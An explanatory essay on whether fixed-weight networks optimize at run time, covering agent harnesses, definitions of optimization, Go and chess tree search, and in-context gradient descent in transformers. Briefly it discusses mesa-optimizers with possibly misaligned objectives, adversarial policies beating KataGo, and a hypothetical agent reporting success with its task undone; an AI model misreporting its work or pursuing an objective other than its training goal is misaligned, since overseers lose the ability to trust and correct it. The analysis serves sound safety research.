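# Whether search, reasoning and agent loops make a fixed neural network an optimizer at run time

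## What stays fixed and what changes when a trained network runs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the developer puts the network to use, and the weights normally stay fixed. Engineers call this period of use run time, or inference.

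A programmer can draw a thousand answers from a network with fixed weights and keep the best one, or put the network inside a program that runs the network's commands on a computer for hours. People disagree about whether anything in such a system optimizes while it runs, and if so, which part. Some describe the deployed network as passive because its weights no longer change, and say that it turns inputs into outputs without aiming at anything. The disagreement is partly about what changes in a running system and partly about the word "optimizer", which researchers use in several different senses.

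### One request from start to finish

Most of the argument today concerns large language models, networks that learn to continue text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on a programmer's own machine. In its example, the user types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", where the README is the file that introduces a software project.

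The model receives much more than that sentence. Codex first puts together general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the name of the current folder, then adds the user's sentence at the end. Software then splits all this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) uses "context" for the token sequence that goes into the model at one call, and "context window" for the hard limit on its length. Ordinary software has assembled this context, and the network has not yet run or changed.

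Next the tokens go through the network from input to output in a forward pass, which for a language model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling rule draws one token from that distribution. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026), an account of language-model agents in aerospace engineering, describes the loop that follows. The software appends the drawn token to the context, runs the network again on the longer context, and repeats this until it draws a token that means "stop". The weights are identical in every pass, but the context changes because it includes the tokens drawn after earlier passes. A fixed network can therefore store intermediate results in the context. However, an unlucky early token also affects all the later ones, and a model that has started on one approach has trouble switching to another.

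A "frozen" model has fixed weights, but its internal state can still change as it runs. Some recent models contain recurrent layers, which compress everything read so far into a fixed-size block of numbers. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) points out that this block, unlike the weights, changes during inference, and that the serving system determines whether to carry it forward or reset it. If the system carries it forward, traces of earlier text can remain after the text itself is gone.

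In Bolin's README example, the model's first response contains some reasoning and a tool call, but no diagram yet. A tool call is structured text that gives the name of a tool and its arguments. Here the tool is the shell, and the command prints the contents of the README. The network can only emit tokens, so Codex runs the command, appends the call and the file's contents to the context, and queries the model again. The context now holds a fact about this particular computer that the user never typed. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the model produces an ordinary message, such as one reporting that the diagram is in place. By then a file on the disk has changed too. Bolin remarks that a coding agent's main output is often the files it edits rather than the message.

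Suppose the user now complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed. Codex sends the whole history again with the complaint at the end, because every request to OpenAI's server is stateless, meaning the server does not need to store the previous one. The model's apparent memory is text that a program on the user's machine keeps and resends. When the history is close to overflowing the context window, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a shorter list of items that represents it. Run-time state, meaning whatever changes while the weights stay fixed, can therefore shrink and lose detail as well as grow.

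The program that does all this is the scaffold, or harness. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook from Leiden University, define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites a similar usage, in which the harness is every part of the system other than the model. Sources disagree about how fixed the harness is. *SIA* (2026) defines it as the fixed code around the model, though the system in that paper updates both its harness and its weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) divides the contents of a harness into memory, skills (tools and other routines that the model can invoke) and protocols (system prompts, rule files, message formats). It treats all three as parts that a system can extend or rearrange without changing the weights. This broader view fits practice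 better, because an agent that edits its own file of standing instructions changes what its next run will do without changing any weights.

### What "optimizer" can mean

The oldest definition used here, proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), is based on how small a target a process hits, regardless of how the process works. If *p* is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one that occurred, the process exerted log₂(1/*p*) bits of optimization. For example, if one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, the process exerted 10 bits.

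A score of ten bits means that an outcome ranks in the top one in 1,024, but the score depends on which outcomes it is compared with. Any readable README scores an enormous number of bits against random strings of characters, while a middling draft scores one bit against the drafts that the same model would usually write, since half of them are at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such measures, makes the baseline explicit as a default distribution over outcomes if nobody acts or if the agent takes some default action. A reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure makes no reference to the number of trials. It also doesn't record when the work took place. Yudkowsky was aware of this and gave the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose programmers did their work once, while the machine has to find good moves afresh in each game.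 That difference is central to whether a frozen network optimizes at run time.

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argued that people use "optimizer" for two different clusters of things. A selection process tries candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs the best. Evaluating one candidate does not make another better or worse, and only the final choice matters. A control process has only one run. A heat-seeking missile, for example, repeatedly reads its sensors and corrects its course. It cannot try several paths and keep the best, and each correction changes which corrections are possible later.

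Demski's examples run from inert to agent-like. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but has no real sensors or actuators. A thermostat has both, plus a rule for correcting deviations. A guided missile may also have a simple model of where its target is, though it probably steers by formula and doesn't compare alternatives. A chess program is a controller, since it plays one game and every move counts, but it chooses each move by selection, evaluating many candidates before it plays one. According to Demski, the best known way to make a powerful controller is to put a search inside it. The search works on a model of the world, but the controller's success depends on the world itself, so a planner that searches well can still fail if its model is bad.

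By this standard the README agent is a controller, because it follows one path, reading a file, acting, and reading the result. If the programmer runs it ten times on ten copies of the project and keeps the version that passes the most tests, she adds selection on top of control without changing the weights. Demski does not treat the line between the two as sharp. He classes a gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds as a case of control because each try costs real money, even though the gambler can try any machine at any time, as in selection.

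*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) looks at whole physical systems rather than their parts. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. For example, a program can compute the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If someone overwrites the guess partway through, the next steps bring it back towards 1.414. A ball rolling in a valley also qualifies, though only weakly. The bottle cap does not qualify, because a water molecule that gets outside the bottle does not tend to go back in.

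Flint lists a feed-forward network that identifies faces in images among the things that are not optimizing systems. Software runs that network once per image, so the classification does not carry over to a network in a loop. One could test the README agent against Flint's definition by deleting its half-finished diagram while it is working. The system as a whole corrects for that disturbance if the agent finds the gap and redraws the diagram, but not if it reports success with the diagram missing. The result would be a matter of degree, depending on the kinds and sizes of disturbance the system can correct for. Even when a system optimizes, it may not be possible to identify a part that does the optimizing. One can do so in a robot that moves a vase but not in a growing tree, and Flint thinks it is often a mistake to demand such a part. The question of whether *the model* is passive may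 therefore have no answer, even if the system optimizes.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets a stricter test. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. The bottle cap fails, however well it works, because its human designer did the searching. Image classifiers generally fail too, because they do not optimize anything themselves, although training optimized them. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that passes the test, which makes it an optimizer produced by another optimizer, the training algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues worried about mesa-optimizers because their objectives may differ from the one used in training.

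They also sketched when training would be likely to produce such a network. Suppose the network will face *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training can spend *P* bits of optimization in all. Giving the network the ability to do *x* bits of search at run time uses up *f*(*x*) of them, and training must spread the remainder over all *N* situations. Each situation then gets

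(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits. Nothing divides the last term by *N*, because the network can aim its whole search at whatever situation has come up. With invented numbers: if each bit of run-time search costs training 20 bits to instil, search pays once there are more than 20 kinds of situation. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it is one. Still, it shows why varied tasks favour working things out on the spot.

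It also shows why engineers might write the search by hand instead of waiting for training to produce it. Training then has to do almost nothing to get the search, so *f*(*x*) falls to about zero, and run-time search helps no matter how few situations there are, up to the limits of the computer. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of game programs with hand-written tree search. Such a program optimizes at run time, but this doesn't make its network a mesa-optimizer, because the search is in the surrounding code. Demski raised a different objection, that the definition leaves out controllers. A system that works like a very capable plant, with no search, might still push hard in a direction nobody wanted.

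One more pair of terms comes from Bayesian statistics. Direct optimization works out a good answer to the problem at hand: given a situation *s* and a score *R*, it looks for

*a*\* = argmax over *a* of *R*(*s*, *a*),

the action with the highest score. Amortised optimization does its work beforehand. It takes many situations together with good answers to them and adjusts the weights *w* of a function *f* to get

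*w*\* = argmin over *w* of the average of *L*(*a*\*, *f*(*s*; *w*)),

where *L* measures how far the function's output is from the good answer. In use, the network simply evaluates *f* on the new situation. The name is an accountant's: a large early cost spreads over many cheap later uses. Extra computing time lets a direct optimizer search further on the problem in front of it. An amortised one has no way to spend the time, and far from its training examples it is only as good as its power to generalise.

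A single forward pass of a language model looks amortised, though people disagree about how much search a deep network could do within one pass. A loop around the network is easier to classify. When AI-safety writers were first discussing the distinction, one commenter thought it quite likely that people would build direct optimizers outside the network, on top of amortised ones, and people have since done so. The commenter's example was AutoGPT, an early program that called a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal.

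### The four parts of the passivity claim

To call a deployed model passive is to make up to four claims, and they do not stand or fall together:

- The weights do not change.
- The same request always gets the same distribution of answers.
- Nothing searches for a target at run time.
- Tests made before release bound what the system will do.

The claim that the weights stay fixed at run time is the safest but the least informative. It holds in ordinary use, though some systems, like the one in *SIA*, update their weights as they run. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that "stateless" means only that the weights don't change, and that deployed products also keep memory in the context and in external stores such as logs, profiles and documents. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a slower process, in which agents' interactions with the world become training data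 and so affect a later set of weights.

A fixed network gives nearly the same distribution of answers whenever it runs with the same full context, settings and internal state. Individual answers still vary because sampling is random, and the serving hardware adds some variation. But the same typed sentence can lead to different distributions in almost any agent, because the rest of the context changes. The likely responses to "Add an architecture diagram" change once the agent has read the README, and a saved note from last week changes them again. *Inference after coding agents* therefore treats the instructions and files available at the start as part of what a researcher must hold fixed to compare runs.

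Fixed weights do not determine whether a system searches. A chess program searches during a game even though its code does not change. The forward pass, the text the model writes for itself and the scaffold have to be examined separately, because the answer can differ between them.

The claim about tests matters most in practice, because people rely on it when they decide to release a model, and it does not follow from the other claims. If an output turns up once in 10,000 draws on average, a tester who draws 1,000 answers has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. A program that draws 50,000 answers from the same model, with the same odds on each draw, will almost certainly produce that output and will keep it if it scores well. A test of the weights in one harness is also weak evidence about the same weights in another, because harnesses differ in what they let a model do. *SkVM*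 (2026) notes that some offer a rich set of file and web-search tools while others allow only basic reading, writing and shell commands, and that some can start further agents to work in parallel.

### Four questions for every case

Whether a running system is an optimizer depends on the definition, so it helps to ask plainer questions about it: what it varies, what scores the variants, what it keeps, and where the loop came from. An engineer may have written the loop, training may have built it into the network, or the model may have created it by writing instructions for its own later steps.

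The README agent varies its next action, following one path without producing competing drafts. Bolin's account describes no explicit score. Until the user complains about the bike shed, the only check on the work is the model's interpretation of what its tools return. The agent keeps the history and the edited file. OpenAI's engineers wrote the loop, but it ends when the model stops emitting tool calls, so the network's output determines how long it runs.

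## Go and chess programs with and without tree search

Unlike the README agent, programs that play Go and chess have an explicit score for their choices. The same weights can also play with or without a search program around them, so any difference in strength must come from what happens at run time.

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, the AI company DeepMind's program for playing Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind trained the program entirely on games against itself. Its network takes in the board and its recent history, and outputs a probability for every possible move and a value between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The simplest way to use the network is to play the move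 with the highest probability, which takes one forward pass.

### How the tree search works

The full program adds Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. The root is the current position, and each branch is a legal move to a new position. "Monte Carlo" refers to the fast, partly random games that older programs played to the end to evaluate a position. AlphaGo Zero uses the network's value estimate instead.

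For every move *a* from a position *s*, the program stores:

- *P*(*s*, *a*), the prior, which is the network's probability for the move
- *N*(*s*, *a*), the visit count, which is how often the search has gone through the move
- *Q*(*s*, *a*), the average value of the positions that the search has reached through it

Each round of the search, called a simulation, starts at the root and follows the move with the highest score:

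*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

Here *N*(*s*) is the total number of visits to all the moves from *s*, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. *Q* is higher for moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is higher for moves that the network rated highly and the search has seldom tried. It shrinks as the search visits a move more often, and grows slowly while the search visits other moves.

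The simulation continues down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network runs once on that position and outputs its value and priors for the moves from there. The program then goes back up the path, adding one to each visit count and updating each average. It flips the sign of the value at each level because what is good for one player is bad for the other. When time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits and keeps only the part of the tree below that move for its next turn.

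A small tree shows how this can change the choice of move. Suppose there are three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and *c* is 1. An untried move has a *Q* of zero. Every score is zero in the first simulation, so we break the tie by choosing the move with the highest prior. The values are invented and are from the point of view of the player choosing the move.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Value found |
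|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.4 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B | +0.2 |

The position after A looks fairly good at first. The next simulation goes one step deeper, to the opponent's most likely reply, where the value is −0.6. This lowers A's average to −0.2, so its score in the third simulation is −0.2 + 0.6 × √2 / 3, or about 0.08. B scores 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42, so the search tries B next. After five simulations B has three visits, A has two and C has none, so the program plays B, whereas the network alone would have played A. C's score has still doubled since the second simulation, and a longer search would eventually try C too.

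No weights changed during this search. The network gave A a high probability but gave a poor value to the position two moves later, and the search was needed to combine those two outputs. The program tries different lines of play and keeps the counts and averages. The network's value scores each line unless the game has ended, in which case the rules determine the score. DeepMind's engineers wrote the loop and gave it the exact rules, so the program can always compute exactly which position a move leads to, but it can still choose a bad move if the network misjudges that position.

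### What the search is worth

Silver and colleagues rated the finished program in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. The network alone had a rating of 3,055 Elo, and the network with search had 5,185. In the Elo system, a player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), so a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone should win about one game in 211,000 against the version with search.

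That last figure is an extrapolation, since Silver and colleagues give no head-to-head score for the two versions. The formula was fairly accurate over a smaller gap. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, an earlier program, which predicts 87 wins in 100 games. It won their match by 89 games to 11, though both programs had much more thinking time than in the games used for the ratings. Even without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, a program with tree search that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

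KataGo, an open-source Go program, shows a similar effect. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the rating of one KataGo network at about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. The estimate rises to 3,063 with 8 simulations per move and to 4,500 with 512, more than 600 points above the best human. Between 8 and 512 simulations, each doubling adds about 240 points on average. The paper is mainly about opponents trained to beat KataGo despite such ratings, so a program with a high rating against ordinary opponents may still lose to one trained to beat it.

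*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) rated the chess programs AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. AlphaZero is DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same design.

| Program | Most probable move | Best value one move ahead | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
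| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

In the middle column, the program runs the network on the position after each legal move and picks the best move. This is already a selection process in Demski's sense, one move deep, although Ruoss and colleagues count it as playing without search.

### How training copies the search into the weights

The bare network is strong largely because DeepMind trained it to imitate its own search. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move and recorded the share of visits that each move received. The training algorithm then adjusted the weights to reduce

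(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty on large weights. In this formula *z* is +1 or −1 depending on who won the game, *v* is the network's value, π(*a*) is the share of visits that move *a* received and *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for it. In the small tree above, the shares are 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. Training on that position would move probability from A to B, and the next search would start from a better guess. AlphaGo Zero repeated this cycle over 29 million games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) arrived at a similar method in parallel. In both, direct optimization in one round becomes amortised optimization in the next.

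Ruoss and colleagues took this much further in chess, using another program's search to produce the training data. They collected 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish, a leading chess engine, score every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds per move, the 15.3 billion scores amount to about 24 years of computing on one machine. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the scores. To choose a move, their program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted score, without examining any later positions.

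The largest version, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorisation cannot explain its puzzle score.

The copy is still clearly weaker than the original. In the tournament the network rated 2,299, against 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data, which gives the network an expected score of about 9 per cent against that version. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves looked like certain wins, it could start one plan and switch to another on the next move, because it had no record of the earlier plan. Ruoss and colleagues addressed this by using Stockfish's choice whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent. The program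 that played on Lichess therefore did use some search, but only in positions that were already won.

The leading chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 computer-chess ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Those ratings come from a different pool of players than the transformer's 2,895, so they aren't directly comparable with it.

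### Look-ahead inside a single forward pass

A network that plays well without a search program might rely on a huge number of stored patterns, or it might work out future moves internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on Leela's network with the tree search removed. The network has separate activations (internal numbers) for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter the activations for one square at a time.

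The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle the player makes a move, the opponent replies and the player follows up. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered board with a different best move, ran the network on it and copied the activations for a single square into a run on the original board. Overwriting the square where the follow-up move would land, at the tenth layer, typically cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Overwriting most other squares had a much smaller effect. A simple classifier could also read the follow-up move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of classifier on a network with random weights.

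This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it. It is weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines. They also picked positions where look-ahead was especially likely.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether a chess network compares alternative lines of play. In 609 positions with two roughly equal lines, interfering with the follow-up square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as we would expect if the network compares them. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move ahead and fainter traces of the seventh, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

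Work on a newer Leela network suggests that it compares moves in parallel. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, identified the 100 internal features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two sets overlapped by only about 7 per cent on average. In one position, the network gave a checkmate in one move a probability of 28.8 per cent, behind another move at 35.8 per cent. Removing one of the player's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the checkmate's probability to 91.7 per cent.

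Failures like this are common in hard puzzles. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were still there, but the last layers shifted from sacrifices towards safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

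These puzzles also show that an external search helps even a network that already looks ahead. In 97 per cent of them, the network's value output was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, but using that information took another forward pass on a later position. With enough simulations, the full engine finds the right moves. A tree search, or a search written out as text, can run for longer on a hard position, whereas a single pass always has the same 15 layers.

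It is less clear whether Leela's network is a mesa-optimizer. Evidence that it compares alternatives has become fairly strong since 2024, but none of these studies has isolated a general procedure inside the network that generates lines of play and ranks them.

### How much training replaces how much search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search computation additional training can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method, then tested saved versions with searches of up to 512 positions per move. On a 9-by-9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in search computation at the same playing strength.

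If a program needs 450 units of computation per move to reach a given rating, it would need about 30 with ten times the training and about 2 with a hundred times the training. More training can't reduce the search below a single position.

Training takes far more compute than any one search, and Jones was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model has the same asymmetry. A developer trains a program once but runs a search on every move, so heavy use favours putting more of the compute into training.

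Every network in the experiment learned from games played with a 64-position search, so more training also meant more search before the network was tested. The exchange rate therefore doesn't fully separate training from search. The result is also specific to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar growth in strength with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, which supports the link between training and strength but not the exchange rate itself.

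### Tree search for mathematical proofs

The same method works outside games if a program can check the results. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, applies it to mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's search so that each position in the tree is a proof state (what remains to be proved) and each move is a tactic (a command that changes the proof state). Visit counts again guide the choice of move.

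The tree has to change for proofs because a tactic can split a goal into several parts, all of which the program must prove. A proof by induction, for example, needs both a starting case and a step from each case to the next. The tree therefore contains special nodes that succeed only if all their branches do. At nodes where the program chooses between tactics, one successful branch is enough.

A Go program can't take back a move after seeing the opponent's reply, whereas a proof program can abandon a dead end, losing only time, and needs to succeed only once. In Demski's terms, the proof program is much closer to pure selection. Its final score is also more reliable, because Lean checks the finished proof exactly, so a misleading value from the network can only waste effort.

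*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces this approach from an earlier system, Hypertree Proof Search, to AlphaProof. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Researchers are still developing the approach. *Reap* (2026), for example, applies Monte Carlo proof search with a lightweight model.

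Besides searching with fixed weights, AlphaProof can continue to train on the particular problem it is trying to solve, which changes its weights while it is in use. Researchers call this test-time reinforcement learning.

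## A small transformer that fits a model to its own input

Nobody has yet isolated a general search procedure inside a chess network, but researchers have made more progress with much smaller transformers that predict sequences of numbers. They derived an optimization procedure that such a transformer could run, then compared it with transformers trained in the ordinary way. The procedure runs within a single forward pass, with no outside program and no change to the weights.

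### Learning from examples in the prompt

If a prompt lists "cheese: fromage" and "bread: pain" and ends with "apple:", a language model will usually continue with "pomme". This is called in-context learning. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, the model recognises the task from a few pairs of inputs and labels, then answers for a new input without updating its weights.

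The French example leaves open how much the model learns from the prompt. Its training data probably included these translations, so the examples may only indicate which familiar task to do. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, removed this possibility by training transformers on sequences that each followed a new rule. In the simplest version, each item is a short list of numbers, and multiplying it by a matrix and adding a little noise gives the next item. The researchers drew a new random matrix for every sequence, so to do well a network had to infer the matrix from the items so far rather than memorise one.

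They suspected that training would produce a mesa-optimizer. At each position, the network would fit a small linear model to the sequence so far and use it to predict the next item. The numbers in this internal model, called Φ, would exist only in the activations and differ from one sequence to the next, unlike the network's weights.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

After *t* items, the score for Φ is the in-context loss

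*L*(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖*s*ⱼ − Φ*s*ⱼ₋₁‖², summed over *j* = 2, …, *t*

where *s*ⱼ is the *j*-th item. Φ*s*ⱼ₋₁ is what the internal model would have predicted for that item, so the loss adds up the squared errors it would have made on the part of the sequence that is already known. Gradient descent reduces a loss by calculating its slope, or gradient, and moving the parameters downhill by a step size η. One step from a starting value Φ₀ gives Φ₀ − η∇*L*(Φ₀). Engineers train whole networks with versions of the same algorithm, but here the training set is the input itself.

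For the sequence 1, 2, 4, Φ is a single number, φ, and the sequence supplies two examples, 1 followed by 2 and 2 followed by 4. The loss is ½(2 − φ)² + ½(4 − 2φ)², and its gradient is 5φ − 10. Starting from φ = 0, the gradient is −10. A step size of 0.1 moves φ to 1, and the model predicts 1 × 4 = 4. A step size of 0.2 moves φ to 2, and the model predicts 2 × 4 = 8, the right continuation.

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets one token use information from others. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far to score how well they match. It then sums the values, weighted by these scores, and adds the result to the current token. Before this sum, most language models apply a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to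 one, but linear attention skips this step.

Proposition 1 in von Oswald and colleagues' paper states that one linear attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the in-context loss. It assumes that each token holds three things: the initial prediction Φ₀*s*ₜ, the current item *s*ₜ and the previous item *s*ₜ₋₁. The weights then need to produce the following:

- The query of the current token is *s*ₜ.
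- The key of token *j* is *s*ⱼ₋₁, the first half of an example.
- The value of token *j* is η(*s*ⱼ − Φ₀*s*ⱼ₋₁), the step size times the initial model's error on that example.

The layer therefore adds

η Σ (*s*ⱼ − Φ₀*s*ⱼ₋₁)(*s*ⱼ₋₁ · *s*ₜ)

to the slot that holds the initial prediction. The gradient of the loss at Φ₀ is −Σ (*s*ⱼ − Φ₀*s*ⱼ₋₁)*s*ⱼ₋₁ᵀ, so the added term equals −η∇*L*(Φ₀)*s*ₜ. The slot started with Φ₀*s*ₜ and now contains (Φ₀ − η∇*L*(Φ₀))*s*ₜ, which is exactly what the linear model would predict after one gradient step.

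For 1, 2, 4, with a starting parameter of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the last token's query is 4:

| Example | Key | Key × query | Value | Added to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 followed by 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 followed by 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

The total is again 4, although the layer never calculates φ = 1. Doubling the step size doubles the values, so the total becomes 8.

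The step size is part of the network's fixed weights, so a single layer cannot adapt it to the sequence, and training can only find one that works well on average. A step size of 0.2 suits 1, 2, 4, but on 2, 4, 8 it moves φ from 0 to 8, and the network predicts 64 instead of 16. Von Oswald and colleagues show in Proposition 2 that extra attention layers can rescale the current item according to the earlier ones, so that a single gradient step comes close to the best fit. In these one-number examples, the rescaling amounts to dividing by the sum of the squared inputs, which is 5 for the first sequence and 20 for the second, and gives φ = 2 for both.

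### Whether training finds this solution

The propositions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The most direct evidence that training can find them comes from earlier experiments. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) trained a single linear attention layer on regression tasks. Each prompt contained ten examples of a new random linear rule, plus one input whose output the layer had to predict.

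On 10,000 new tasks, the trained layer and a layer with hand-constructed weights made almost the same predictions. The researchers then averaged the two layers' weights, after correcting a difference in scale that doesn't affect the output, and the averaged layer did just as well. Both layers also got worse in the same way on inputs from a wider range than in training, as we would expect from a fixed step size. This is about as close as anyone in this field has come to directly identifying the algorithm, though the network had only one layer and no softmax.

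The sequence experiments were harder because each token held only the current item, so the network had to assemble the pairs itself. To test whether it did, Von Oswald and colleagues used probes, which are simple linear models trained to estimate a quantity from a network's activations. At position 50, a probe could recover item 49 almost perfectly from the first layer's output. Probes could recover earlier items mainly in tasks where each item revealed only part of the underlying state, so a good prediction required several items. In later layers, probes estimated the next item more accurately with each layer and with more context, as the theory predicts.

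The researchers also compared full transformers, which use softmax, to the predicted algorithm. The errors of three-layer and seven-layer transformers fell with context length almost as they did for three and seven steps of the algorithm, respectively. This match is more impressive because the researchers had tuned the algorithm for its own best performance, not to imitate the networks. It is still weaker evidence than the match in weights, because different algorithms can have similar error curves. Even in deep networks with only linear attention, the researchers had difficulty interpreting the trained weights as their algorithm, although they could compress them from 3,200 numbers per attention head in each layer to 16.

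Another test was to build the optimization in. If ordinary layers slowly approximate the best linear fit, then a layer that calculates it exactly should beat them. Von Oswald and colleagues designed such a layer and called it the mesa-layer. For keys *k*ⱼ and values *v*ⱼ it computes

Φ̂ = argmin over Φ of ½ Σ ‖*v*ⱼ − Φ*k*ⱼ‖² + ‖Φ‖² / 2λ

and applies Φ̂ to the query. The last term is a penalty on large parameters, and training sets its strength through λ. One mesa-layer strongly outperformed one linear attention layer, and six linear layers came close to it without catching up. A network with just two attention layers, one ordinary layer to assemble the pairs and one mesa-layer, did best of all the models they tried, including seven-layer transformers.

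This result fits the theory but is only weak evidence for it, because an exact solver for linear problems should help on such tasks however ordinary transformers handle them. The mesa-layer also differs from the other networks because researchers wrote its optimization into the architecture, and training determined only its inputs.

The theory did explain one odd result, a brief rise in error that researchers have also seen in large language models. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks regression tasks in the form input, answer, input, answer. Because the networks had learned to pair every item with the next, they also paired each answer with the unrelated input after it, and their error rose before it fell. An ordinary least-squares fit that made the same false pairings had the same temporary rise.

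*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that applies the same linear attention layer several times in a row. It proves that the best weights, within a restricted form, carry out one gradient descent step per pass through the layer, with inputs rescaled to suit the typical data, and that an idealised version of training gets close to those weights. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and noiseless linear rules.

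### Whether language models learn this way

Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged that their findings might not carry over to language models, which are trained on text rather than regression problems. The constructions prove that some transformer weights perform gradient descent in context. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue that supporters of the theory confused this with the claim that the weights of real language models do so, which does not follow.

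They give several reasons for doubt. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, the construction for regression would set more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in the query and key matrices to zero. The real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also divides by the number of examples, and it is unclear how a model would obtain that number. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but shuffling the examples in a prompt changes language models' answers considerably.

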